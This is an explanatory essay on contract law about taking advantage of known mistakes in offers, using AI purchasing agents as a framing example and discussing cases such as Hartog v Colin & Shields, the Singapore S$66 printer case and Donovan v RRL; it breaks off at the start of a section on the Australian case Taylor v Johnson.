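# Taking Advantage of Known Mistakes: Contract Law and AI Agents

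## What does it mean to take advantage of a known mistake?

A party takes advantage of a known mistake when it recognises that the other side has made an error in stating a contract's terms, keeps quiet, and then tries to hold the other side to those terms. In the usual example, a seller leaves a digit out of a price and a buyer who notices the error hurries to order. English lawyers call this "snapping up" the offer. The phrase comes from an 1880 judgment, and an English judge was still quoting it in 2008, as Cartwright (2009) shows in *Unilateral Mistake in the English Courts*.

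The error in such cases is a slip, meaning that someone gives the wrong price, unit, quantity or payee and so fails to express what they meant. A shop that deliberately sells printers at a loss and regrets it a week later has made an unwise choice rather than a slip, because it said what it meant, and no court will undo the sale because of that regret.

Until recently, the party who noticed the mistake was nearly always a person. Now it may be an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as buying or negotiating on someone's behalf. The person or firm it acts for is the principal, and the other side of the transaction is the counterparty. The agent itself has no assets or obligations, and any contract its order produces is between the principal and the counterparty.

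The cases and rules that follow come mainly from England, Singapore and the United States. All three are common law systems, in which judges have built much of contract law case by case. Courts in England and Singapore read each other's decisions closely but do not always agree. For example, they disagree about how much the party who benefits from a mistake must have known.

### A printer at $39.90

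Suppose a firm tells its AI agent to buy 10 printers at up to $4,000 each. The agent finds the right model on a seller's website at $39.90. Other shops charge close to $4,000 for it, and it is clear from the digits that the seller meant $3,990 and misplaced the decimal point. Ten printers would cost the firm $399 instead of $39,900. The instruction doesn't rule out this purchase, since $39.90 is below the $4,000 limit.

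In a variant, the website shows the correct price of $3,990 per printer, and the mistake is in the instruction. The firm wants 10 printers for an office of ten people, but the person writing the instruction types 100. An agent that follows the instruction literally will spend $399,000.

The example is invented, but the first version is close to a real dispute. In January 2003 a worker using a training template accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett Packard laser printer on several Singapore websites from the normal S$3,854 to S$66. Before the seller noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Six of them sued to enforce their orders and lost. The case, *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), went up to the Singapore Court of Appeal.

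### Offer, acceptance and the objective principle

A contract normally forms when one party offers definite terms and the other accepts them. Online, both steps can happen without anyone on the seller's side seeing them. In the Singapore case, the parties agreed that, at first sight, a contract arose each time the seller's automated system logged an order as a "successful transaction". They also agreed that the same principles apply to written, spoken and internet contracts.

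When someone's words do not match what they meant, a court holds them to what their words and conduct reasonably convey. Lawyers call this the objective principle. It means that a contract can exist even when the parties' intentions differ. In *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller GmbH & Company KG* (2010), the UK Supreme Court said that whether a contract exists depends on what passed between the parties and not on their "subjective state of mind".

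The classic statement comes from Mr Justice Blackburn in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case about a sale of oats. A person may behave in such a way that a reasonable observer would believe he was agreeing to the other party's terms. If the other party enters the contract relying on that belief, the first person must perform as if he had intended to agree.

The best-known American illustration is a sale that the seller said was a joke. On a Saturday night before Christmas in 1952, W. O. Lucy, a lumberman and farmer, walked into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant in Virginia with a partly filled bottle of whiskey and bet that Zehmer would not take $50,000 for his farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later testified that he had been bluffing to make Lucy admit that he did not have the money, and that he had whispered this to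 his wife when he asked her to sign. In *W. O. Lucy and J. C. Lucy v. A. H. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia doubted the story but held that Zehmer had to sell even if it was true. The two men had discussed the deal for about forty minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the paper so that his wife would sign it too, and Lucy had taken it seriously. The next day Lucy arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and the day after that he hired a lawyer to check the title.

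This can look harsh, but judges have justified it in two ways. The first is commercial certainty, the reason the Singapore Court of Appeal gave in 2005. If private intentions counted, anyone who regretted a deal could claim to have meant something else, and the other side would have no good way to disprove it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a later dispute over trades made by software, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) returned to this point, warning of "intolerable uncertainty" if a party could escape an apparent agreement by asserting its undisclosed view of the terms. The second justification is reliance. Someone who takes words at face value may act on them, as Lucy did, and will lose out if the speaker can take them back. Lord Diplock, quoted in *Great Debates in Contract Law*, treated the principle as one example of a wider rule that harmful reliance on another person's conduct can create legal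 rights.

So a mistake alone does not get anyone out of a contract. Suppose the printer seller meant to type $3,990 but typed $3,690. A buyer would assume the lower price was an ordinary discount. If the order goes through, the seller has to deliver at $3,690, even if its mistake was honest.

### What changes when the other side knows

If a buyer sees that the price in the $39.90 listing is wrong, the second part of Blackburn's test fails. This buyer orders while believing that the seller is not agreeing to sell at that price.

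The justifications for enforcement also fail. The words have not misled the buyer, so there is no innocent reliance to protect. Commercial certainty does not obviously require enforcement either, since the buyer was never in doubt about what the seller meant. *Unilateral Mistake in Contract* (Yeo, 2004) argues that a party who knows the other is mistaken about the terms has no legitimate expectation that a court will enforce them as written.

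The modern statement of the principle and this limit both come from the 1871 oats case. Another judge in that case, Mr Justice Hannen, said that a person need not keep a promise in a sense that the recipient knew he did not intend. The Virginia court included a similar exception when it ruled against Zehmer, saying that an undisclosed intention is irrelevant unless the other party knows of it. Lucy's case would have been much weaker if he had overheard the whisper about a joke.

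American lawyers also have a rule for when two parties attach different meanings to a term. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints it from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law. If only one party knows about the difference, the other party's meaning prevails. The same applies if only one party has reason to know about it. Otherwise, neither party has to accept the other's meaning, and there may be no agreement at all.

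Lawyers disagree about whether courts make an exception when one side knows of the other's mistake. On one account, which Yeo regards as settled law, they do. Courts normally ignore what people privately intended, but they consider it when the other side was aware of it. According to a textbook passage that the Singapore Court of Appeal adopted in 2020, there is no exception. A court that considers the buyer's knowledge is still reading the seller's words from the outside, by working out what this particular buyer had reason to believe the seller was communicating. On this view, the seller's private thoughts matter only to the extent that the buyer understood them.

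The two accounts give the same result for a buyer who plainly knew of the mistake. A third explanation rests on the buyer's behaviour. On this view, a buyer who knows of the slip and sues anyway is, as Yeo puts it, "acting shabbily", and forfeits the right to insist on the literal words. A court might extend this reasoning to a buyer who did not know of the mistake but ought to have noticed it. That extension is contested, partly because it brings in something like a duty of good faith, and English law recognises no such general duty between negotiating parties. As Cartwright explains, each side may look after its own interests as long as it does not actively mislead the other.

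One could also object that the seller was careless and shouldn't be protected at all. Yeo notes that the Singapore seller could probably have caught the S$66 price more easily than its customers could, for instance with an automatic check for prices outside a normal range. If the aim were to put losses on whoever could most easily have prevented them, this would favor the buyers. The argument is fair when a buyer missed the error, but much weaker when the buyer saw it, because that buyer only had to ask about the price or not order.

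When a court refuses to enforce such a contract, it may treat the contract as void or as voidable. A void contract never had legal effect, while a voidable one stands until the party entitled to set it aside does so. The difference matters most to outsiders. Suppose the firm gets its ten printers for $399 and resells them to a school that doesn't know about the mistake. If the original contract was void, the school cannot acquire rights under it. If it was voidable, a court deciding whether to undo it would consider any rights the school had acquired in good faith, as the Singapore Court of Appeal explained. In the leading English case, *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound that was meant to be per piece, and the court treated the contract as void.

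### Mistaken payments and mistaken instructions

So far the mistake has been in a term that a counterparty offered. Two other kinds of mistake occur in similar dealings, and people can easily misapply the rules for misstated terms to them.

One is a mistaken payment. Suppose the firm buys its 10 printers at the proper price, receives an invoice for $39,900, and pays it twice. Nobody offered or accepted anything when the second payment went through, so there is no bargain for a court to interpret or refuse to enforce. The firm's claim to get its money back falls under the law of restitution, which makes a recipient return a gain it has no right to. The standard example is *Kelly v Solari* (1841), where an insurer paid out £200 on a life policy because it had overlooked a note that the policy had lapsed. *Unjust Enrichment* (Carr, 2026) sets out the questions English courts now ask about such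 claims: whether the defendant gained, whether the gain came at the claimant's expense, whether it was unjust, and whether the defendant has a defence.

None of those questions requires the claimant to show that the recipient knew about the mistake. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1999), the House of Lords recognised a general right to recover money paid by mistake, subject to defences, and held that it can apply even where the recipient took the money honestly. The law therefore treats innocence differently for the two kinds of slip. An innocent buyer who orders at $3,690 keeps the bargain because there is a contract to rely on. An innocent seller who receives $39,900 twice will normally have to return one of the payments, because no contract covers the second.

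The other is a mistaken instruction from a principal to its own agent, as when the firm types "100 printers" for an office of ten. The agent is on the same side as the person who made the mistake. The seller has probably done nothing wrong and noticed nothing odd, since companies do order printers by the hundred. The objective principle protects people who rely in good faith on what words appear to mean, so in this case it protects the seller. If the agent had authority to place the order, the firm may well have to pay for all 100.

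The agent is then the only participant in a position to catch the error before it does any harm. Whether it should follow the words, follow the evident purpose, or stop and ask depends on what an agent owes its principal. The latitude English law gives negotiating parties doesn't help answer that question, because an agent is supposed to serve its principal, not bargain against it.

Acting on the two mistakes in the printer example would also affect the principal in opposite ways. Carrying out the mistaken instruction would cost the firm $359,100 more than it meant to spend. Ordering from the mistaken listing would save it $39,501, all at the seller's expense, if the contract held up.

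## When does the law refuse to enforce a mistaken offer?

An English court will refuse to enforce a mistaken offer if the mistake concerns a term of the contract, such as the price, and the person who accepted the offer knew about the mistake. The earliest cases behind this rule were about land and animal skins, and the mistaken party got stronger protection in the animal skins case.

### From land to hare skins

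In *Webster v Cecil* (1861), Cecil rejected Webster's offer of £2,000 for some property. He then wrote to Webster offering to sell it for £1,250, a figure he had miscalculated, according to LawTeacher's *Mistake Cases*. Webster accepted. When Cecil refused to go ahead, Webster asked for specific performance, a court order to carry out a promise instead of paying damages.

The judge, Lord Romilly, refused to order specific performance, which courts have discretion to withhold where it would cause hardship. Webster also could hardly have believed that an owner who had just turned down his £2,000 would now sell for £750 less.

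Cecil may not have been entirely safe, though. In *Redevco UK One Limited v W H Smith plc*, a Northern Ireland judge, Gillen (2008), quoted a textbook passage saying that a court that withholds specific performance denies only that remedy. The contract otherwise still binds, and the buyer can claim damages. If that is right, Webster could still have tried to recover the difference between £1,250 and what the land was worth.

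In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a Belgian furrier sued a firm of London hide merchants for damages and lost. The merchants had sent him a written offer of 30,000 Argentine hare skins: 10,000 winter skins at 10d (ten old pence) per pound, 10,000 half hares at 6d and 10,000 summer skins at 5d. They had meant to quote those prices per piece. A winter skin weighed about a third of a pound, so the written price came to roughly 3d a skin instead of the intended 10d.

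Hartog accepted, the merchants did not deliver, and he claimed his lost profit. The merchants' lawyer undertook to prove that Hartog had known about the mistake. Hartog had not confessed to this, so Mr Justice Singleton looked at what he had seen and heard before the offer arrived.

The two sides had talked and written to each other about these skins for some time, always at a price per piece, and neither had used the unit in the offer before. The trade generally priced the skins per piece too. Hartog's witnesses suggested otherwise, but they had dealt very little in Argentine hare skins, and the judge preferred the merchants' witness, a Mr Wilcox. The price also pointed to a mistake. On 3 November, twenty days before the offer, the merchants had quoted Hartog 10d per piece for winter skins. Wilcox said that the price had at some point dropped to 9d, but nothing in the market could explain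 3d.

Hartog's own conduct weakened his case. On the day of the offer, he agreed to resell the winter skins to a Mr Caytan at 11d per pound, which he presented as evidence of good faith. The judge thought the resale suggested bad faith, because Caytan could not say what the total price was. The judge suspected that the two men had arranged to divide "the spoil".

Singleton found that Hartog knew of the mistake and that he could not reasonably have believed the offer reflected the merchants' real intention. Lawyers still argue about whether the second finding would have been enough without the first. Either way, Hartog had no contract to sue on, so he could not get damages. This protected the merchants much more than the refusal of specific performance protected Cecil.

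### When the other side doesn't notice

The result changes if the person accepting is unaware of the error. In June 1982, solicitors for a landlord, Centrovincial Estates, invited a tenant by letter to agree to a new rent of £65,000. According to Obiter Ratio's *Centrovincial Estates plc v Merchant Investors Assurance Company Ltd*, the tenant's company secretary agreed the next day, and the landlord immediately telephoned and wrote to protest. The Court of Appeal held that a clear offer and acceptance make a binding contract even if the offeror has privately made a mistake, as long as the other side did not know of it.

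As Gillen concluded from the case, the tenant didn't need to show that it had acted on the letter or lost anything by it. The landlord also protested as soon as it had the reply, so the tenant had almost no time to act on the £65,000 figure. Reliance therefore explains little of the result, and commercial certainty explains it better.

Gillen's own case shows that a recipient can be quite surprised by an offer and still hold the other side to it. The retailer W H Smith rented a shop in Belfast for £745,000 a year. When the rent came up for review in 2006, W H Smith's surveyor valued the shop at about £718,000 and argued against any increase, while the landlord's opening figure was £957,000. In January 2007 the surveyor wrote a formal settlement offer of £775,000, in both figures and words, when he meant £745,000. Nobody in his office checked the letter.

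The landlord's surveyor told his client that he was "very surprised" by the offer and that without it he would probably have recommended accepting no increase. He assumed that W H Smith wanted to avoid the delay and uncertainty of arbitration, and he advised accepting at once. Gillen held that W H Smith had to pay the £775,000 because the landlord's side neither knew of the mistake nor had any real reason to suspect one. The extra £30,000 was a rise of about 4%, negotiators often change position for reasons they don't disclose, and surveyors normally take great care over such letters.

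A decent landlord might give the money back, but Gillen relied on a 1974 Court of Appeal decision, *Riverlate Properties v Paul*, which rejected that as a legal standard. The tenant in that case had gained from an error in the lease that neither she nor her solicitor noticed. The court accepted that some "high-minded men" might agree to a fresh bargain, but said that most people would not, and that the law should not require it of someone whose conscience was clear when the deal was made.

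### A mistake about the goods

A mistake does not always release the person who made it from the contract, even if the other side knows about it. This limit comes from *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 case about a sale of oats.

Smith, a farmer, showed a sample of oats to Hughes, who trained racehorses. Hughes ordered forty to fifty quarters, an old measure of grain. After the first sixteen arrived, he refused to pay because the oats were from that season and racehorses could eat only old ones. Smith had said nothing false, and the oats matched the sample. At the trial, the judge told the jury to find for Hughes if Hughes believed the oats were old and Smith knew that he believed this. The jury found for Hughes, and Smith appealed.

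The appeal judges ordered a new trial because this instruction was too generous to Hughes. He might have believed only that the oats were old, or he might have believed that Smith was promising him old oats. Mr Justice Blackburn compared this to the difference between a buyer who thinks a horse is sound and a buyer who thinks the seller has guaranteed that it is sound. The second buyer is wrong about the contract, not just the horse, and a seller who knows this can't hold the buyer to a deal without the guarantee.

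Chief Justice Cockburn gave the example of someone who buys an estate knowing that there is a mine under it, when the seller does not know. He said that a buyer of "tender conscience" might feel unable to go through with the purchase, but that the sale would undoubtedly bind the seller.

### Silence over a wrong date

*Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008) is a hard test of this limit because Dreyfus noticed Statoil's error and deliberately kept quiet. Statoil had sold Dreyfus a shipload of liquefied petroleum gas, and Dreyfus owed Statoil demurrage, a charge for keeping a ship longer than the contract allows. Unloading finished on 24 October 2006, but Statoil's analyst, Mr Rostrup, misread the shipowners' papers and calculated too low a charge, as if unloading had finished on 13 October.

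Cartwright recounts that Dreyfus's negotiator, Mr Hodge, realised what had happened. He and his colleagues decided to wait and see whether Rostrup would notice. Rostrup didn't, and the companies settled for a little over $100,000.

Mr Justice Aikens held that Statoil could not escape this settlement on the ground of mistake. Rostrup had used the wrong date to calculate the sum, but the date was not a term of the agreement. The parties had agreed on the sum that Rostrup meant to propose. Statoil also argued that the court had a wider power, based on fairness, to set aside a contract when one side knows that the other has made a fundamental mistake of fact. Aikens said that no such power existed, and that even if it had, he would not have used it here, because the mistake was entirely due to Rostrup's carelessness.

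Dreyfus was legally free to say nothing about the mistake, but it did not keep the saving. After Statoil discovered the error, the companies agreed on a second, higher settlement of nearly $540,000, and Aikens held that it was binding and replaced the first.

### Is the line between terms and facts defensible?

The simplest defence is that enforcing the first Statoil settlement would have held both sides to something they had agreed to. Unlike Hartog and the merchants, who had different prices in mind, Statoil and Dreyfus had the same one in mind, even if Statoil had a bad reason for agreeing to it.

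People can also protect themselves against mistakes of fact. In *Bell v Lever Bros* (1932), which Cartwright quotes, Lord Atkin said that parties who agree on the same terms must look to the contract itself for protection from facts they don't know. Hughes could have asked Smith to promise that the oats were old. Statoil could have made its settlement depend on the unloading date. But it is hard to see what clause would protect a seller against mistyping the price, since the seller could mistype that clause too.

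It is also unclear where a duty to speak would stop. In almost every sale, one side knows more than the other, often because it has done research. A buyer who had to tell the landowner about the mine would have much less reason to look for one. Stevens (2005), in *Snapping at an Offer*, an email to other contract lawyers, defended the rule more bluntly: "We are allowed to exploit the stupidity of others." He criticised a New Zealand statute that, as he read it, let people out of contracts for fundamental mistakes that the other side knew about.

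The research argument works well for the mine case but not very well for Statoil's. Dreyfus hadn't uncovered anything through skill or effort. The correct date was in documents that Statoil already had, and Hodge only noticed that Rostrup had misread them. Letting Dreyfus keep the saving would not encourage anyone to look for useful information.

Carelessness doesn't separate the two kinds of case either. Aikens faulted Rostrup for not reading his papers properly, but the hare-skin merchants, who owed Hartog nothing, were careless too.

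Cartwright considers an alternative rule, under which a court could give a remedy for any mistake that was fundamental to one party's decision and known to the other, with exceptions where, for instance, the mistake was inexcusable or the mistaken party had taken the risk. Two sets of model rules for European contract law already take this approach. He also suggests that English judges might have reached a similar rule themselves. The old courts of equity, which developed remedies based on conscience, set aside contracts that one party had obtained by an innocent false statement, partly because it was wrong to insist on the bargain after learning the truth. They might have objected just as much to deliberate silence. Cartwright accepts that extending the remedy to silence would be a significant further step, because a person who keeps quiet has not caused the mistake.

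This alternative might not have helped Statoil. Rostrup admitted that he would have avoided the error if he had looked through the documents properly, and a court could easily have found the error inexcusable. The alternative would probably matter more to consumers, who can't be expected to check everything a commercial trader would. Cartwright himself doubts that the standards of commercial dealing should extend to every case.

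The line makes sense if Hartog should have lost because he and the merchants never agreed on a price, since Statoil and Dreyfus did agree on one. It is harder to justify if he should have lost for behaving badly, because Hodge behaved in much the same way. Sage, in *Reconciling contract law's objective and subjective standards*, argues that the law's concern with what people say and its concern with what they mean both express minimum standards of decency in business. Anyone who takes that view has to explain why decency requires a trader to point out a wrong unit but not a wrong date.

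It can also be hard to tell whether a mistake is about a term or about the calculations behind it. If Cecil added up his figures wrongly and wrote down the total he reached, he meant to write £1,250, and his mistake was in the calculations, as Rostrup's was. If he reached the right total but wrote it down wrongly, his mistake was about a term. Webster would have received the same letter either way and had the same reason to doubt it.

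On balance, the distinction seems sound as a rule about when people have agreed, and it spares courts from deciding how much traders should have told each other. It is a weaker defence of what Dreyfus did. A narrower exception for obvious errors in the data behind a price would not affect the buyer in the mine example, though courts would have to decide which errors were obvious enough.

### No contract, or a contract on the intended terms?

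Suppose that one party is mistaken about a term of its offer and the other party knows. In *Hartog*, the judge treated the contract as void. Aikens thought it clearer to say that there had never been a contract. A court could instead hold the party who snapped up the offer to the terms that the mistaken party meant.

Contract lawyers debated a mistaken offer by email in December 2005, after someone who meant to sell a single share for 610,000 yen offered shares at 1 yen each. Swan (2005), in *Snapping at an Offer*, thought a buyer clearly could not enforce the lower price, because an error of three to one had been enough to prevent enforcement in *Hartog* and this error was 610,000 to one.

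Kramer (2005), in *Snapping at an Offer*, asked whether the buyer might have to pay the 610,000 yen. He argued that an offer means what it reasonably appears to mean in its context, and that the seller here could sensibly have intended only one price. A buyer who says "I accept" therefore accepts that price. Kramer cited *Mannai v Eagle Star* (1997), in which the House of Lords upheld a tenant's notice to end a lease despite a small error, because the recipient could see what the tenant meant. He acknowledged that *Mannai* was about a notice rather than a contract, and that few cases dealt with his question directly.

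Stevens replied that the buyer did not have to pay. People are bound by the impression they give, and the buyer had never given the impression of being willing to pay 610,000 yen for a share. He also said that if the market collapsed and 1 yen became a good price for the seller, the buyer could not use the seller's mistake to get out of the deal. That seems fair, but it doesn't fit easily with the idea that no contract ever existed, since either side should then be free to walk away. It looks more like a contract that only the mistaken party can escape.

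The dispute continued in academic journals. *Contract Formation and the Fog of Rectification* (Etherton, 2015), a lecture by a then senior English judge, describes the contract scholar David McLauchlan's position. McLauchlan starts from what each side led the other to believe. Hartog had negotiated at a price per piece and then accepted without comment. The merchants, who had not noticed their own slip, could reasonably think he was agreeing to pay per piece. So if they had delivered the skins, McLauchlan argues, they could have claimed the per-piece price.

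Etherton was not convinced by that route. He pointed out that the only authority Blackburn cited for his 1871 test was *Freeman v Cooke*, a case about estoppel, not about making contracts. Estoppel can stop people from denying something they have led others to believe. Etherton preferred to use it directly. On his view, there should be no contract if the buyer should have realised that there was some mistake but could not reasonably have worked out what the seller meant. If the buyer should also have known the intended term and accepted without saying anything, estoppel would probably bind the buyer to it. Hartog could therefore have owed the per-piece price on Etherton's view as well as McLauchlan's.

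English courts already do something similar with signed documents through rectification, an order correcting a written contract so that it records what the parties agreed. Usually both parties missed the error. Etherton explains that a court will also rectify for a unilateral mistake, but normally only if the other party knew of it and acted in a way that makes it unconscionable to rely on the document. Deliberately ignoring the obvious can count as knowledge. In *Thomas Bates v Wyndham's*, reported by Estates Gazette, landlords accidentally left arbitration out of a rent review clause. The tenants noticed and kept quiet, and the Court of Appeal held that the landlords had met the conditions for rectification. The test is strict because the order can impose terms that the other party never meant to accept.

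*It's their mistake, but is it their problem?* (2022), by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, describes a house purchase by one of its authors. The sellers' solicitor sent a contract with a price £50,000 too low. The author thought the sellers could almost certainly have claimed the £50,000 later if the buyer had kept quiet and completed the purchase.

Binding the buyer to the intended terms works well in that situation, because the buyer had already agreed to buy one house and knew the real price. It works much less well for an order from a website. Suppose someone sees the $39.90 printer and orders 1,000 to resell, expecting to pay $39,900. At the intended price of $3,990 each, the buyer would owe $3.99 million for printers they would never have ordered at that price. The order would also show the $39.90 price, so the seller could not easily claim to have believed that the buyer was agreeing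 to pay more. Treating the contract as void is better there, because it denies the buyer the windfall without creating an enormous debt.

The choice of remedy matters less for the firm that needs only ten printers. If an employee spots the error and orders anyway, the firm either gets no printers or has to pay the full price, which it can afford.

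## How much must the other side have known?

Hartog never admitted knowing about the hide merchants' mistake, and buyers in his position rarely do. So a court has to infer what the buyer thought from other evidence, then decide whether it was bad enough to defeat the contract. Courts in Singapore, the United States and Australia have set the threshold at different levels, and English courts have not clearly set one.

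Actual knowledge means the buyer realised there was a mistake. It includes wilful blindness, where someone suspects the truth and avoids finding out. Lawyers sometimes call this Nelsonian knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who raised a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. Constructive knowledge means a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have realised there was a mistake, whether or not the buyer did.

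A buyer has actual knowledge if they see the $39.90 printer, think "they've misplaced the decimal point" and order it. The same is true if they think the price looks wrong and choose not to check because they might find out that it is. But a buyer has only constructive knowledge if they know what such printers cost but are ordering fifty different items in a hurry, without really looking at the prices.

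A judge can infer a person's state of mind from the circumstances, like any other fact, as the Singapore Court of Appeal explained in 2005. The judge can consider the price, the customs of the trade, and the buyer's experience and behaviour, and only has to conclude that the buyer was probably aware of the error. The judge may also consider what a reasonable person would have noticed, which makes actual knowledge easy to confuse with constructive knowledge. But what a reasonable person would have noticed is only evidence of what the buyer actually knew, and buyers can answer it by showing that they were unusually inexperienced or distracted. Distraction does not help a buyer when the issue is constructive knowledge.

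### The S$66 printers

The Singapore printer case shows how much evidence an online purchase can leave. According to V K Rajah, the judge who tried the case in 2004, the trainee worked for a company related to the seller, Digilandmall, and on 8 January 2003 uploaded dummy values to a live website instead of the test site. Digilandmall's own website and a Hewlett Packard site it ran both began to offer a product called "55" for S$66. Nobody at Digilandmall noticed until the morning of 13 January, when a customer phoned to ask whether the price was right.

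By then, six friends had spent part of the night ordering 1,606 printers for a total of S$105,996. At the normal price, the printers would have cost S$6,189,524.

Chwee Kin Keong, a 29-year-old businessman and former banker, was the first of them to hear about the offer. At 1.17 a.m. he got an instant message about it from a friend who had just ordered three of the printers and thought that someone had posted the wrong price. Chwee replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". He wanted to buy as many as he could. The friend told him that the printers normally sold for at least S$3,000 to S$4,000. When the friend wondered what would happen if the seller did not honour the orders, Chwee suggested suing.

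Chwee ordered 100 printers at about 2.05 a.m. Just before 3 a.m. he emailed 54 friends and business associates, saying that he didn't know whether the price was an error but that there was no harm in trying.

Word reached the other five through calls and messages, and four of them searched online before they ordered. Tan Wei Teck, a tax accountant, searched to find out whether the model existed and whether he could resell it for more than S$66. He ordered 180. Mark Yeow found that it usually sold for about US$2,000. He first ordered ten printers and eventually ordered 760 in total, the last 600 within about three minutes. He also woke his brother, who asked him to order some without saying how many, and Yeow ordered another 330 for him. Malcolm Tan, a practising lawyer, advised Tan Wei Teck that a successful order would be binding and then ordered 100 himself.

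Ow Eng Hwee, who ordered 136 printers, had the best case of the six. He had noticed that "55" was an odd name for a printer. After his first two orders, he looked at Digilandmall's own site, found the same S$66 price there, and took this as a sign that the price was not a mistake. Later that morning he phoned the seller to confirm his orders, but nobody called him back.

### Why the buyers lost

The buyers said they had been thinking about profit and that the possibility of a mistake had not really occurred to them. They argued that sellers sometimes cut prices drastically to clear old stock, and that knowing other shops charged US$2,000 was not the same as knowing that S$66 was an error.

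Rajah didn't believe them. They could not have worked out their profit without learning the normal price, and the gap between that and the listed price was far too big for an ordinary discount. The website marked its promotions with a "P" in a yellow circle, and this printer had no such mark. Malcolm Tan said he had assumed the model was obsolete, but Rajah asked what he would have done with 100 obsolete commercial printers. When Tan mentioned the orders to another lawyer the next morning, she immediately thought the price was a mistake.

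Tan Wei Teck's evidence was particularly weak. He had sworn in a written statement that he had wondered whether the price was a mistake. At trial he said the statement was wrong and blamed his previous solicitors for the wording.

Chwee gave up his appeal except on legal costs, and the other five lost theirs. The Court of Appeal agreed with them that neither wanting a profit nor ordering in a hurry proves that someone knew about an error, but a judge could consider both, together with the searches and the size of the orders. The court had a slight reservation about Ow, whose phone call suggested good faith. It still thought that someone with his doubts should have waited until morning and asked before ordering, and it took the call as a sign that he had never lost those doubts. Yeow's brother knew nothing, but he had left everything to Yeow, so the court treated Yeow as his agent and attributed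 Yeow's knowledge to him.

Rajah said he had nothing against bargain hunting, and suggested that someone buying a printer for their own use might not be guilty of snapping up the offer. It is hard to see why personal use should matter if the buyer knew about the mistake, because the seller never agreed to sell even one printer at S$66. The number ordered is more useful as evidence of what the buyer knew, since someone who buys 760 printers to resell has almost certainly thought hard about the price, and someone who buys just one may not have. No court had to decide whether personal use matters, because none of the other 778 people who had placed orders tried to enforce them.

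### The Singapore test

The two Singapore courts reached the same result but disagreed about the law. Rajah thought constructive knowledge was enough to make a contract void. The Court of Appeal held that only actual knowledge, including wilful blindness, makes it void. A careless buyer who takes the price at face value is still relying on the seller's words, so the court saw no reason to depart from the objective principle.

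The Court of Appeal also gave sellers a fallback in equity, where the contract is voidable if the buyer had constructive knowledge of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake can be unconscionable, but carelessness isn't, because the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care.

The court said that a judge cannot call someone's conduct unconscionable because of facts that the person didn't know. So a seller who falls back on constructive knowledge must still show that the buyer had some awareness, such as a suspicion that he chose not to mention. That is very close to wilful blindness, which would make the contract void. The court hardly separated the two. It accepted that Tan Wei Teck and Ow had actual knowledge, and added that it could have set their orders aside in equity even if they hadn't.

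The fallback is still useful in doubtful cases. A judge who is not convinced that the buyer knew about the mistake can set the contract aside anyway, and can do so on terms that protect innocent third parties.

Rajah's broader rule would help sellers, because a seller with hundreds of orders can hardly prove what each buyer was thinking. Rajah suggested that the court might expect buyers to show that they had not known of the mistake if they could have discovered it with a simple search on the same screen.

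But as Yeo pointed out before the appeal, the seller was careless too, and had the first chance to notice the error. If buyers lose the contract under a rule based on carelessness alone, it isn't obvious why the seller should be released from it. Courts can solve most of the problem of proof by inferring actual knowledge from an absurd price, so they don't also need to penalise the few buyers who honestly missed the error.

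### A Jaguar for $25,995

American law is more generous to the party who made the mistake. Section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies when one party was mistaken about a basic assumption behind the contract and the mistake materially affects the exchange to that party's disadvantage. The mistaken party can set the contract aside if it does not bear the risk of the mistake and can show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

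"Reason to know" covers constructive knowledge, and the seller does not also have to prove that the buyer behaved badly. A seller can also get relief on grounds of unconscionability, even if the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp*, California's chief justice, George (2001), adopted the unconscionability part of the section in a case about a misprinted car advertisement.

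In April 1997 a Lexus dealer asked a local newspaper to replace a 1995 Jaguar in its advertisement with a 1994 model priced at $25,995. The newspaper changed the price but not the car. Brian Donovan saw the advertisement and visited a Jaguar dealership, where similar 1995 cars cost $8,000 to $10,000 more. The next day he and his wife test-drove the advertised Jaguar. They noticed its high mileage, worn tires and what looked like rust, but decided it was still a very good deal. When Donovan offered to pay the advertised price, the salesperson said it was a mistake. The sales manager apologised, offered to pay for Donovan's fuel and time, and quoted $37,016 instead. Donovan sued.

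The trial court found that Donovan had not known about the mistake before the dealer's staff told him, but he still lost. The dealer had meant to charge $37,995 for the car, so the advertised price was 32% too low. If the court had enforced that price, the dealer would have lost more than $9,000 of what it had invested in the car, and Donovan would have received a $12,000 windfall. George considered that result unconscionable. The dealer had not checked a final proof of the advertisement, but ordinary carelessness did not bar it from relief. A California statute also made it unlawful for a dealer to refuse to sell a car at the advertised price, and a dealer could lose its license for violating it. George held that the law of mistake still applied, so the statute did not bar relief either.

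In Singapore, "unconscionable" therefore describes how the buyer behaved, whereas in *Donovan*, where Donovan had done nothing wrong, it describes how harsh the outcome would be.

Justice Werdegar, in a dissent that one colleague joined, objected that the dealer had never asked the court to rescind the contract, so neither side had presented evidence about whether enforcing it would be unconscionable. Werdegar suspected that enforcement would have made little difference to the dealer's finances. That worry about this version of the rule is reasonable, because a $12,000 loss might ruin a private seller and barely affect a large dealership, even though the percentage error is the same for both.

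The decision is easier to accept because Donovan had lost very little. The answer might have been different if he had acted on the price in a way the dealer could not put right. George contrasted Donovan's position with an earlier California case in which the other party had reasonably relied on a mistaken bid and could not be restored to its original position.

If an English court had found a contract on these facts, it would probably have enforced it. In the Centrovincial case, the landlord mistakenly proposed a rent of £65,000 and protested just as quickly, but it still lost because the tenant hadn't known of the mistake.

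### Keeping the seller in the dark

The leading Australian case, *Taylor v Johnson* (1983), puts more weight on what the buyer did to stop the seller from discovering her mistake. Johnson agreed to sell about ten acres of land for $15,000. She thought the documents said $15,000 per acre, or about $150,000 in total (Allsop 2019, *Unconscionability*).

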